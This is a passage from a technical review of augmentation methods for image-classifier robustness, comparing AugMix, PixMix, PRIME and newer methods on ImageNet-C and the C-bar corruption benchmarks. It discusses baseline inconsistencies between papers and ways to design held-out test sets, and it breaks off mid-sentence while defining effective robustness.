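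Some of these conditions are hard to check. For example, "a pretrained ResNet-50" no longer identifies one set of weights. PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* explains how to swap the older ResNet-50 weights for newer ones by changing one address in the code.

### One network, several baselines

An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 in *PRIME* and the original benchmark paper, 80.6 in the AugMix paper by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, and 78.2 in the PixMix paper by Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues. All of these networks misclassify 23.9% of clean images, so the difference can't be detected from clean error. The largest gap, 3.9 points of mCE, corresponds to about 3 percentage points of error on corrupted images. A new method could seem to gain that much just from being compared with a baseline from another paper.

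Comparing each method with the baseline from its own paper helps, but it does not make the papers agree. These are the scores for AugMix on a ResNet-50:

| Source | Ordinary training | AugMix | Gain | How the AugMix network trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues | 80.6 | 68.4 | 12.2 | 180 epochs from random weights, with consistency loss |
| *PRIME* | 76.7 | 65.3 | 11.4 | Ready-made network |
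| Huang and colleagues (IPMix) | 78.6 | 68.5 | 10.1 | 180 epochs at a low learning rate |
| Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues | 78.2 | 71.0 | 7.2 | 90 epochs from pretrained weights, no consistency loss |
| *Suppress and Diversify* | 76.7 | 72.8 | 3.9 | 90 epochs, with PyTorch's standard AugMix module |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. PyTorch's module only produces the blended images, so the last network was probably also trained without a consistency loss. The two networks with the smallest gains had the shortest training and no consistency loss (probably, in the last network's case), so the table cannot separate the effects of short training and the missing loss.

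The AugMix paper's 12.2-point gain over ordinary training may overstate the method's benefit. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues mention 180 epochs only for AugMix and AutoAugment, which suggests that the ordinary network trained for less time. AugMix's 4.3-point lead over AutoAugment, which reached a mean corruption error of 72.7 without the operations that overlap with the test, is better evidence because both methods were trained for 180 epochs.

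### How much of PixMix's lead depends on the AugMix figure

In their own comparison, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues found PixMix ahead of AugMix by 5.2 points (65.8 against 71.0). The lead halves to 2.6 points if we use the AugMix paper's own figure of 68.4. If we use the 65.3 that Ecosyste.ms lists for the downloadable AugMix network, PixMix is half a point behind. Measured from the baseline in each method's own paper, PixMix improved by 12.4 points and AugMix by 12.2.

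Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues left out AugMix's consistency loss to keep the comparison fair, since the loss needs at least three times the memory per batch. That is a reasonable way to compare the two kinds of image at similar memory use. But the loss is part of AugMix as published, so the score of 71.0 is for only part of the method.

The comparison with 68.4 isn't fair either. AugMix's network processed three versions of each training image in each of 180 epochs, or 540 in all. PixMix's network processed 90 versions of each image after pretraining, or about 180 in all if pretraining took the usual 90 epochs. PixMix had the advantages of a pretrained start, the contrast and brightness operations, and 18,930 extra pictures.

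Averaging the corruption errors within each group shows where the methods differ:

| Corruptions | AugMix, own paper | AugMix, PixMix paper | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 66.0 | 69.7 | 52.0 |
| Blur | 70.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
| Weather | 68.0 | 65.8 | 60.0 |
| Digital | 68.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |

PixMix's lead over the published AugMix comes entirely from the three noise corruptions. On the other twelve corruptions, AugMix averages 69.1 and PixMix 69.3, because PixMix is 8 points better on weather but 8 points worse on blur, and these differences nearly cancel out. On this evidence, AugMix is the better choice for images blurred by camera shake, whichever AugMix figure is used.

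PixMix's lead over AugMix on CIFAR-10-C also depends on which paper's results are used. For the same Wide ResNet design, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues report an error of 26.4% with ordinary training and 9.5% with PixMix, and Huang and colleagues report the same figures. But Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues report 12.4% for AugMix, which gives PixMix a lead of 2.9 points, while Huang and colleagues report 10.0%, which reduces the lead to 0.5. The consistency loss plausibly explains the difference, since it reduced error by 1.9 points in AugMix's own ablation.

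### What "without domain-specific priors" means

A prior is an assumption built into a method before training. A method works "without domain-specific priors" if its designers used neither the test corruptions nor knowledge of where the model will be deployed.

Neither AugMix nor PixMix requires information about deployment conditions, such as pictures of foggy roads or camera specifications. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues also used the same AugMix settings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

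It is less clear how much the test corruptions influenced the design of each method. AugMix's designers consulted the list of test corruptions only to remove operations that overlapped with it. PixMix's designers kept two overlapping operations, contrast and brightness. They also measured the error of nine combinations of two PixMix settings on CIFAR-100-C. Their default had the lowest error, 30.5%, and the worst combination had 31.6%. Even if they chose the default for that reason, it lowered the error by only about a percentage point.

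Both methods also depend on hand-picked operations, such as rotating and posterizing, that rarely change what a photograph shows. Choosing them relies on knowledge about photographs that may not carry over to X-rays or satellite images, where a slight change of shade can matter. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues warn that careless augmentation can change the correct label, for example when a colour change turns a bird into a different class. PixMix also depends on its curated pictures.

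"No deployment data" would therefore be a more accurate description of both methods than "no priors".

### Training on noise

Other methods come closer to the test corruptions by adding noise to the training images. The simplest adds speckle noise, one of the benchmark's four extra corruptions. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a randomly chosen region of each image. Adversarial noise training (ANT), from Rusak and colleagues, trains a second network to produce noise that causes the classifier to make errors, and trains the classifier on images with that noise added.

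Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen test corruptions, so Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise in Patch Gaussian with uniform noise when they compared the method with AugMix. They tuned this version, Patch Uniform, over 30 settings. It lowered corruption error by an average of 12 points on the three test noises and 5 points on the other corruptions.

Training with speckle noise helps even less against blur. In the supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks (2021) reports that it lowered a ResNet-50's average error on the four blurs only from 65% to 62%, while AugMix lowered the error to 54%.

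Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues put noise-based methods in a separate table because these methods nearly overlap with the test corruptions, which may give them an unfair advantage. Speckle noise lowered the mCE from the baseline of 78.2 to 72.7, and ANT lowered it to 67.0. EDSR reached 65.4, slightly better than PixMix. EDSR adds noise to the weights of an image-to-image network, then passes each image through it.

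Comparing noise-based methods separately makes sense, but it is hard to decide which methods belong in that group. The noise table includes EDSR, which adds noise to weights rather than pixels, while PixMix improves most on noise even though it adds none. A method's name and list of operations are therefore weak evidence of how closely its training images resemble the test images.

### PRIME

*PRIME* (2021) replaces the hand-picked operations with three families of random transformations. The first applies a random filter that mixes each pixel with its neighbours, the second moves pixels around smoothly, and the third changes the colours. Each family follows the maximum-entropy distribution for a given strength and smoothness, which favours particular transformations as little as possible. PRIME then builds three chains of up to three transformations and averages their outputs with the original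 image, much as AugMix does.

The colour transformation shows how noise-like images can arise without any noise. It changes a colour value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, to

$$x' = x + \sum_n \beta_n \sin(\pi n x)$$

where the $\beta_n$ are small random numbers. On ImageNet, $n$ can be as high as 500. At $n = 250$, one step on the 0–255 scale moves the sine by about half a cycle. Two neighbouring pixels that differ by a single step can then shift in opposite directions, and a smooth patch of sky becomes grainy.

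On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the colour transformation alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on noise from 27.3% to 67.4%. Accuracy on weather corruptions stayed about the same, going from 54.8% to 54.4%.

On the full ImageNet, PRIME reached an mCE of 57.5 with a ResNet-50, against 65.3 for AugMix. The training was not equal, because the PRIME network started from pretrained weights and trained for 100 more epochs without a consistency loss, while the AugMix network was ready-made. The ImageNet-100 experiment is closer to a fair test because it used the same network design and 100 epochs for every method. PRIME's accuracy on the corrupted images was 71.6%, against 60.7% for AugMix, but its clean accuracy was lower (85.9% against 88.7%).

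PRIME still relies on human judgement, because its designers set the maximum strengths of its transformations by looking at sample images and making sure the objects stayed recognizable. They suggest using it for medical images, but somebody would first have to check that the transformations don't change the diagnosis.

PRIME also offers a real case of a method whose advantage appears only at the higher severities. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10-C for a ResNet-18:

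| Severity | AugMix | PRIME | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 94.2% | −1.0 |
| 1 | 93.1% | 92.8% | −0.3 |
| 2 | 91.8% | 91.6% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 89.9% | 90.4% | +0.5 |
| 4 | 86.7% | 88.6% | +1.9 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 85.6% | +3.9 |
| Mean of 1–5 | 88.6% | 89.8% | +1.2 |

Reporting only severity 5 would have made PRIME's advantage look three times as large as it is on average, and would have left out the small losses on clean and mildly corrupted images.

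### DeepAugment and IPMix

DeepAugment extends the idea behind EDSR. It randomly changes the weights of two networks, one built to increase image resolution and one built to compress and reconstruct images, and saves the distorted images they produce. The classifier trains on these together with the originals. This takes more preparation than AugMix or PRIME because it requires training the two networks and generating the images in advance. DeepAugment also uses what the networks learned in their own training. PRIME's designers could not apply DeepAugment to CIFAR-100.

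*PRIME* reports an mCE of 60.4 for DeepAugment alone and 53.6 for DeepAugment with AugMix. The classifier seems to learn different things from the two methods. Hendrycks reports that a ResNet-50's average error on blur is 54% with AugMix, 55% with DeepAugment and 45% with both.

Combining DeepAugment with PRIME instead of AugMix lowers mCE further, to 51.3, but most of this improvement is again on noise. Average accuracy rises from 58.1% to 59.9% over all fifteen corruptions, but only from 57.7% to 58.1% over the twelve that are not noise. On blur, the combination with AugMix is better by about 3 points.

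IPMix combines the structure of AugMix with the pictures of PixMix. It runs several chains. Some apply ordinary operations to the image, and others mix in fractals, which may cover the whole image, a square patch or a long, thin strip. IPMix then averages the chains and blends the result with the original.

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s for 180 epochs and obtained mCEs of 63.0 with IPMix, 65.4 with PixMix and 68.5 with AugMix. IPMix's mCE rose to 65.1 without the patches and to 66.2 without the ordinary operations. They state that IPMix's operations do not overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions, but the operations they name include brightness, which is one of the fifteen corruptions.

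### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) compares several general augmentation methods under one 90-epoch recipe for ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 76.7 |
| CutMix | 76.9% | 76.9 |
| RandAugment | 76.5% | 73.7 |
| AutoAugment | 76.4% | 73.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3 |

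TrivialAugment applies a single random operation at a random strength, yet it beat AugMix by 2.5 points. This doesn't show that it is better than AugMix as published, which had twice as many epochs and a consistency loss. The two methods also permit different operations, because TrivialAugment normally includes brightness and contrast. The baseline is doubtful too, because the paper's mCEs for ordinary ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and SqueezeNet match those from 2019 to the decimal, which suggests they come from older networks or published figures.

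A modern training recipe made a bigger difference than any method in the table. It lowered the ResNet-50's mCE to 66.5, about level with PixMix, and raised clean accuracy to 80.7%. The recipe trains the model for 600 epochs with TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix and several other techniques, and tests it on slightly larger images. If a new method uses such a recipe, readers can learn very little about the method itself by comparing its mCE with AugMix's older 68.4.

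The paper's own method, also called Suppress and Diversify, can be combined with any of these. Early in training, it keeps the half of the filters in the network's first layers whose responses change least between clean and corrupted images, and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed and shuffled copies. Adding it to the modern recipe lowered mCE from 66.5 to 61.5, but also lowered clean accuracy from 80.7% to 79.5%.

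The method chooses filters by comparing clean images with copies that have altered contrast and added noise, changes similar to the test corruptions. This overlap seems to matter little, however. A ResNet-18 reached 34.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C with these copies and 34.7% with copies made by RandAugment, compared with 32.9% for the baseline.

Variation between training runs is a greater concern. Over eight random seeds, the method's accuracy with a ResNet-18 ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. Every run beat the baseline, by 1.3 to 4.7 points. This variation is larger than many of the differences between published methods, although the paper calls it minimal. Since most papers report a single run on ImageNet-C, a lead of one or two points should be treated as weak evidence that one method is better.

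*Suppress and Diversify* includes no results for PixMix, PRIME or DeepAugment, so placing the newer work beside them means combining papers. The table does this for ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 |
| PixMix | 77.4% | 65.8 |
| AugMix, ready-made network | 77.5% | 65.3 |
| IPMix | 77.8% | 63.0 |
| Modern recipe with Suppress and Diversify | 79.5% | 61.5 |
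| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 60.4 |
| PRIME | 77.0% | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment with PRIME | 75.5% | 51.3 |

AugMix's published scores alone span 7.5 points, so the order of the first five or six rows could easily change if all methods used the same training recipe. The two combinations' lead is more convincing, although they also have the lowest clean accuracy. The 2026 method does not beat PRIME, from 2021, even with a much longer training recipe.

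In 2025, a Wide ResNet trained partly on computer-generated images had 6.5% error on CIFAR-10-C, lower than IPMix's best figure of 7.5%. But the 2025 network had extra training images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

Changing the network can matter as much as changing the augmentation. In *Suppress and Diversify*, ConvNeXt-base, which is newer and larger than ResNet-50, reached an mCE of 53.6 with only a modern training recipe. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has the same mCE, but ConvNeXt-base's clean accuracy was 84.0%, about 8 points higher.

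## Testing on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark

AugMix's blends can look like motion blur, and PRIME's colour changes can look like noise. If such resemblances explain why these methods do well on ImageNet-C, their gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues tested this by measuring how close augmentations come to the benchmark's corruptions. They then built two new test sets, CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar, from corruptions unlike the original fifteen. (Papers print the names with a bar over the last C.)

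### Shifted copies and motion blur

Mintun and colleagues began with a toy experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained several networks on blends of randomly altered copies of each image, much as AugMix does, but used a single type of operation for each network. None of the networks trained on blur. On images with motion blur, the networks trained with geometric operations such as shifts did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour operations did no better.

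Because overlaid shifted copies imitate motion blur, leaving it off the list of training operations did not keep blurred-looking images out of training.

### Minimal sample distance

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a network trained with only standard augmentation. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the list of numbers that this layer produces for an image $x$. They describe a transformation $t$, which can be an augmentation or a corruption, by how far it moves those numbers on average:

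$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

The average here is over 100 training images. The *minimal sample distance* (MSD) between an augmentation scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is then

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A}\,\big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

$A$ is a set of 100,000 random augmentations from the scheme, and the second term averages 100 random versions of the corruption. MSD is therefore the distance from the typical corruption to the closest augmentation.

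Distance to the closest augmentation can rank schemes differently from distance to the average augmentation. Suppose that $f$ has only two dimensions and that the corruption lies at (3, 0). One scheme produces augmentations at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), and another always produces (1.5, 0). The varied scheme has the lower MSD (1 against 1.5), although its average is farther from the corruption (2.6 against 1.5).

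Mintun and colleagues based MSD on the closest augmentation because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Because MSD uses only the closest augmentation, it can only fall as more are drawn, so comparing schemes requires drawing the same number from each.

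### The test on 512 augmentation schemes

AugMix has nine basic operations, which form $2^9 = 512$ subsets. Mintun and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with each subset and compared the network's error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with the subset's MSD. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the subsets by MSD gives the same order as ranking them by error.

The correlation was above 0.6 for twelve of the fifteen corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). Schemes with solarize, which can create bright pixels, were much closer to impulse noise than schemes without it. Adding horizontal shifts likewise brought schemes much closer to motion blur.

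The three failures were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a single statistic that varies a lot between ordinary images, so the network's features may represent it poorly. Fog was a partial failure. Its correlation over the 512 schemes was 0.68, but for AutoAugment, which they tested separately, the distance did not predict the error on fog.

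Every operation appears in half of the 512 schemes, so the schemes overlap heavily, and a high correlation may come largely from one or two useful operations. A further experiment gives stronger evidence that resemblance to the test corruptions itself matters. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix transformations, sorted them by their distance to those corruptions, and trained networks on fixed subsets. About 100 of the closest transformations were enough to beat regular AugMix, by roughly one percentage point at best. Training on the most distant ones was about five points worse. About 1,000 random transformations matched AugMix, so unlimited variety seems less important than a few relevant examples.

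### How ImageNet-C-bar was built

Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online. These included warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and patterns that cover part of the picture. Each had ten strengths, all mild enough that a person could still interpret the image.

They then assembled 100,000 possible test sets, each with ten corruptions at five severities. An ordinary network's average error on each set had to be within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. Without this condition, the search would probably have picked the hardest corruptions, because strong distortions tend to lie farther from everything else.

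For every possible test set, they measured the distance from each new corruption to the nearest one in ImageNet-C, then kept the ten corruption types that contributed most to these distances. They fixed this procedure before seeing any augmentation method's results, so they did not choose corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

ImageNet-C-bar contains five kinds of noise (blue sample, plasma, brown, Perlin and single-frequency), concentric sine waves, a checkerboard, sparkles, inverse sparkles and caustic refraction, which looks like a view through rippling water. CIFAR-10-C-bar shares five of these ten corruptions and adds circular motion blur, lines, ripples, a pinch-and-twirl warp and colour fringes.

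### How much of each gain remained

The *retained gain* is a method's improvement on the new test set divided by its improvement on the original one:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{E^{\text{baseline}}_{\text{new}} - E^{\text{method}}_{\text{new}}}{E^{\text{baseline}}_{\text{original}} - E^{\text{method}}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $E$ is the average corruption error. The baselines in Mintun and colleagues' experiments had errors of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar, and 27.0% and 27.1% on the two CIFAR-10 sets. Their error rates give these results:

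| Method | Gain on original set | Gain on C-bar set | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| AutoAugment | 3.1 points | 2.0 points | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment* | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix* | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| Adversarial noise training* | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized images | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
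| AutoAugment | 7.6 | 6.1 | 80% |
| AugMix | 15.9 | 11.1 | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 10.0 | 3.3 | 33% |

\* Ready-made model with different training from the baseline.

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix improves nearly five times as much as Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C-bar. The benefit of Patch Gaussian's noise carries over poorly to a test set with different kinds of corruption.

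The share of its gain that a method keeps does not alone show which method is best. AutoAugment keeps a larger share than DeepAugment with AugMix, but it lowers error on ImageNet-C-bar by only 2.0 points, compared with 9.4 for the combination.

The ready-made models lack a baseline with matching training. If such a baseline had an error two points higher on both sets, DeepAugment with AugMix would retain 60% of its gain instead of 55%, and adversarial noise training would retain 51% instead of 41%. The main table of CIFAR-10 results also has a misprint. It lists AugMix errors of 11.1% and 16.0% with a difference of 5.9 points, which should be 4.9, as in the appendix.

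The new corruptions are not simply harder than those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. For two of them, error on the two sets differed by at most 1.1 points, and the other three had 2.3 to 3.4 points lower error on ImageNet-C-bar.

### How much depends on one or two corruptions

Nearly half of AugMix's gain on ImageNet-C-bar comes from blue sample noise, on which error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues note that this corruption is conceptually similar to impulse noise in the original benchmark, and that their distance measure may be wrong to place it far from the benchmark's corruptions.

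They also calculated the averages without blue sample noise and the checkerboard. The baseline's average error was 57.4%, AugMix's 54.3%, AutoAugment's 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's 57.2%. Excluding the two corruptions lowered AugMix's retained gain from 60% to about 35%, and AutoAugment's from 65% to about 3%. A percentage based on ten corruptions is therefore a rough estimate, even if repeated training runs agree closely.

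The result also varies with the dataset. The accuracies in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* imply that AugMix's gain on the new corruptions was 80% of its gain on the original ones for CIFAR-10, 78% for CIFAR-100 and only 26% for TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, however, the new corruptions were easier for the baseline, whose accuracy was 31.0% on them and 24.7% on the original ones.

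The same experiments confirm that gains from noise training transfer poorly. Adding random noise to Random Erasing, which blanks out part of each training image, raised accuracy by 12.2 points on CIFAR-10-C but by only 3.0 on CIFAR-10-C-bar.

Random Erasing alone had the opposite pattern, with gains of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 7.9 on CIFAR-10-C-bar. Its retained gain is 600%, mostly because the gain on the original set was so small. The gain may be larger on the new set because the lines and checkerboard there hide parts of the image, much as erased patches do. The new set is "dissimilar" only to the original benchmark, so its corruptions may still resemble what a particular method trains on.

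### Why PixMix gains more on the new set

PixMix did far better on ImageNet-C-bar than any of these methods. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues report that it lowered a ResNet-50's error from 61.0% to 44.3%, while AugMix lowered it to 56.5%.

PixMix reduces error on ImageNet-C by about 10.4 points when the reported mCE results are converted to plain error rates. It reduces error on ImageNet-C-bar by 16.7 points, about 160% as much. This is strong evidence that PixMix does not merely fit the original fifteen corruptions.

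The gain was very uneven, however:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric sine waves | 86% | 83% | 48% |
| Single-frequency noise | 80% | 76% | 47% |
| Plasma noise | 77% | 71% | 48% |
| Blue sample noise | 62% | 51% | 40% |
| Inverse sparkles | 78% | 75% | 65% |
| Brown noise | 45% | 42% | 34% |
| Checkerboard | 55% | 48% | 48% |
| Sparkles | 38% | 36% | 33% |
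| Perlin noise | 41% | 38% | 37% |
| Caustic refraction | 48% | 45% | 44% |

Three corruptions (sine waves, single-frequency noise and plasma noise) account for 60% of PixMix's gain. On the other seven, error fell by an average of 9.4 points, close to the gain on ImageNet-C.

The fractals and feature visualizations that PixMix blends in may well resemble those three corruptions. Plasma patterns are usually fractals, and feature visualizations from a network's early layers often show repeated stripes. Both help. The error on ImageNet-C-bar was 47.4% with fractals alone and 45.3% with visualizations from ResNets alone.

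CIFAR-10-C-bar has none of the three corruptions, and PixMix kept only slightly more of its gain there than AugMix did. PixMix's gain fell from 16.9 points on CIFAR-10-C to 12.8 on CIFAR-10-C-bar, so 76% of it remained, compared with 71% for AugMix. This fits the idea that resemblance inflated the ImageNet result, although the two datasets also differ in image size and in how the networks were trained.

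Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues did not measure how close PixMix's images come to either set of corruptions. This could be done with MSD or with the method in *PRIME*, which measures the distance from each corrupted image to the most similar of 100 augmented versions of the same picture. By the second method, the average distance to ImageNet-C, in thousandths, was 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME, while the medians differed less, at 2.6 and 1.6. Measuring PixMix's images with and without the fractals would show whether the fractals bring them closer to the sine waves and plasma noise. Training without the fractals would show whether the gain on those corruptions disappears.

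Some of the other ImageNet-C-bar figures in the PixMix paper look doubtful. Adversarial noise training has an error of 61.0% and speckle noise training 62.1%, and the same two numbers appear for a different test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Mintun and colleagues found that adversarial noise training beat their baseline by 3.8 points, but in the PixMix paper it exactly matches the baseline. EDSR's figures are not duplicated in this way. On ImageNet-C, EDSR was about equal to PixMix, with a slightly better mCE, but its error on ImageNet-C-bar was 54.7%, about ten points worse.

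### The frequency explanation

Resemblance does not explain why a method would make a network worse at some corruptions, as noise training does with fog and contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed an explanation based on frequency. Fourier analysis writes an image as a sum of waves, from low frequencies (broad changes) to high ones (fine detail). For an image $X$ and its corrupted version $C(X)$, they measured the share of the change that is in high frequencies:

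$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

$H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values. The share is relatively high for noise and many kinds of blur, but low for fog and contrast because they change the image broadly.

Yin and colleagues argue that noise training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely more on low frequencies. The network then classifies noisy images more accurately but makes more errors when fog or low contrast disturbs the low frequencies. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the fine detail filtered out. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% on Gaussian blur and fell from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast.

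The explanation works less well for low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same frequency profile as fog and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to artificial low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog at severity 5 fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Matching a corruption's frequencies is evidently not enough to prepare a network for it. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad structure, because natural images carry more of their information at low frequencies.

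Frequency may still explain some results that visual similarity cannot. Training on images in the style of paintings keeps only 33% of its ImageNet-C gain on ImageNet-C-bar, although these images don't resemble the corruptions in either set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mainly helps with high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new set. It did lower error by 9.8 points on single-frequency noise and by 5.1 points on concentric sine waves.

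### Holding out whole corruption types

A more direct test is to train on most of the corruptions and keep one type back. Yin and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, training a separate network for each held-out corruption and severity. They could not run motion blur or snow during training, so each network trained on twelve other corruptions. These are average accuracies on some of the held-out types:

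| Held-out corruption | Ordinary training | Training on the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 90.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 93.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 94.5% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 90.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 94.1% |

The network gained most on held-out corruptions that closely resemble ones in the training set. When shot noise was held out, for example, speckle noise and impulse noise stayed in. Nothing in the training set closely resembles fog, and the network gained almost nothing on it. Accuracy on fog was already high, which left less room for improvement, but some remained, since AutoAugment reached 94.6%.

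Recent work still uses this kind of test, sometimes with very similar corruptions for training and testing. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) trained teacher networks on the fifteen standard corruptions. They then trained student networks on clean images from another dataset, pushing them to represent similarities between images as the teachers did. They tested with the benchmark's four validation corruptions. CIFAR-10 teachers raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 students across clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 52.0% to 57.4%.

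This result shows transfer between datasets, but it is only a weak test of transfer between corruptions. The teachers had trained on three kinds of noise and several blurs, and the students were tested on similar corruptions, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Mintun and colleagues had already warned that the four validation corruptions are too similar to the main fifteen to test transfer to new corruptions.

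The C-bar sets are a stronger check and are still used. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), for example, compares augmentation methods on both the original and the C-bar versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But their corruptions have been public since 2021, so researchers can tune methods to them as well.

### Choosing held-out corruptions

Mintun and colleagues compare corruption robustness to an ordinary learning problem in which the augmentations are the training data and the corruptions are the test data. Seen this way, the datasets are tiny, with around ten basic operations for training and fifteen corruptions for testing. They recommend separate validation and test sets of dissimilar corruptions. A researcher could build them as follows:

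1. *List many candidates before training.* Include damage that the system may meet in use, as well as types missing from ImageNet-C, such as glare, partial obstruction and colour fringes. About 30 gives some choice.
2. *Match the difficulty.* Set the severities so that a model with ordinary training has about the same average error as on the original benchmark. Look at the strongest examples to make sure that people can still recognize the objects.
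3. *Measure the distance to the original benchmark.* Keep the candidates that are farthest from it, but look at them too, because the measure missed the likeness between blue sample noise and impulse noise. Keep some low-frequency and some high-frequency corruptions.
4. *Divide the corruptions by family.* If one kind of noise is in the validation set, put all similar kinds there too. Splitting by severity, or putting shot noise on one side and speckle noise on the other, would make the test too easy.
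5. *Fix the test set before comparing methods.* Choosing corruptions because they are far from one method's augmentations would bias the comparison against that method. Measure those distances afterwards, to help explain the results.
6. *Tune only on the validation corruptions, then run the test once.* Report the error on each corruption and the gain in percentage points next to the retained gain. Recalculate both with each corruption left out in turn. If removing one changes the ranking of the methods, the test set is too small to settle which is better.

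## Testing on natural distribution shift

The C-bar corruptions are still synthetic. Two large studies from 2020 disagree about whether gains on corruption benchmarks transfer to unaltered photographs. Taori and colleagues often found little or no transfer. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found that augmentation helped on several natural shifts, and called this a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test sets.

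### What changes in each test set

| Test set | Contents | What differs from the training images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | Unplanned differences in selection |
| ObjectNet | Objects from 113 ImageNet classes in varied scenes | Background, rotation and viewpoint |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust | Video frames in 30 and 24 broad classes | Source of the images, and small changes from frame to frame |
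| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Chosen to be hard for that network |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 classes | Style and texture |
| Real Blurry Images | 1,000 photographs from Flickr in 100 classes | Real blur |
| StreetView StoreFronts | Shop fronts in 20 types of business | Country, year or camera |
| DeepFashion Remixed | Photographs of clothing | Size, occlusion, viewpoint or zoom |

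The last two come with their own training sets, so researchers have to train a new model for them. The others can test any ImageNet classifier.

ImageNetV2 was meant to match the original ImageNet test set, yet models' accuracy is 11 to 14 points lower on it. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues mention a later analysis that found a statistical bias in how the new images were selected and estimated that correcting for it would shrink the drop to 3.6 points. In an experiment that Taori and colleagues cite, however, people did about equally well on the old and new images.

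Each video set provides two tests. In the first, the classifier labels one frame from each clip. In the second, it also labels up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, and a mistake on any of them counts as a failure. The second test measures consistency more than recognition.

Gains on ImageNet-A can overstate progress. A ResNet-50 scores close to zero because the set consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Among models better than a ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so a large gain on ImageNet-A may reflect a small general improvement.

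### Effective robustness

Like relative mCE, effective robustness is meant to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori and colleagues measure it by comparing each model's accuracy under distribution shift with the accuracy predicted from its accuracy on the standard test set.

They start with models that had standard training on ImageNet and no special treatment for robustness. For each one, they take its accuracy on the original test set and its accuracy on the shifted set, and convert both from $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. This transformation, the logit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. They then fit a straight line through the models. Converting the line back to ordinary percentages gives a function $\beta$, the expected accuracy under shift for a given original accuracy. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is its distance above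 that expectation:

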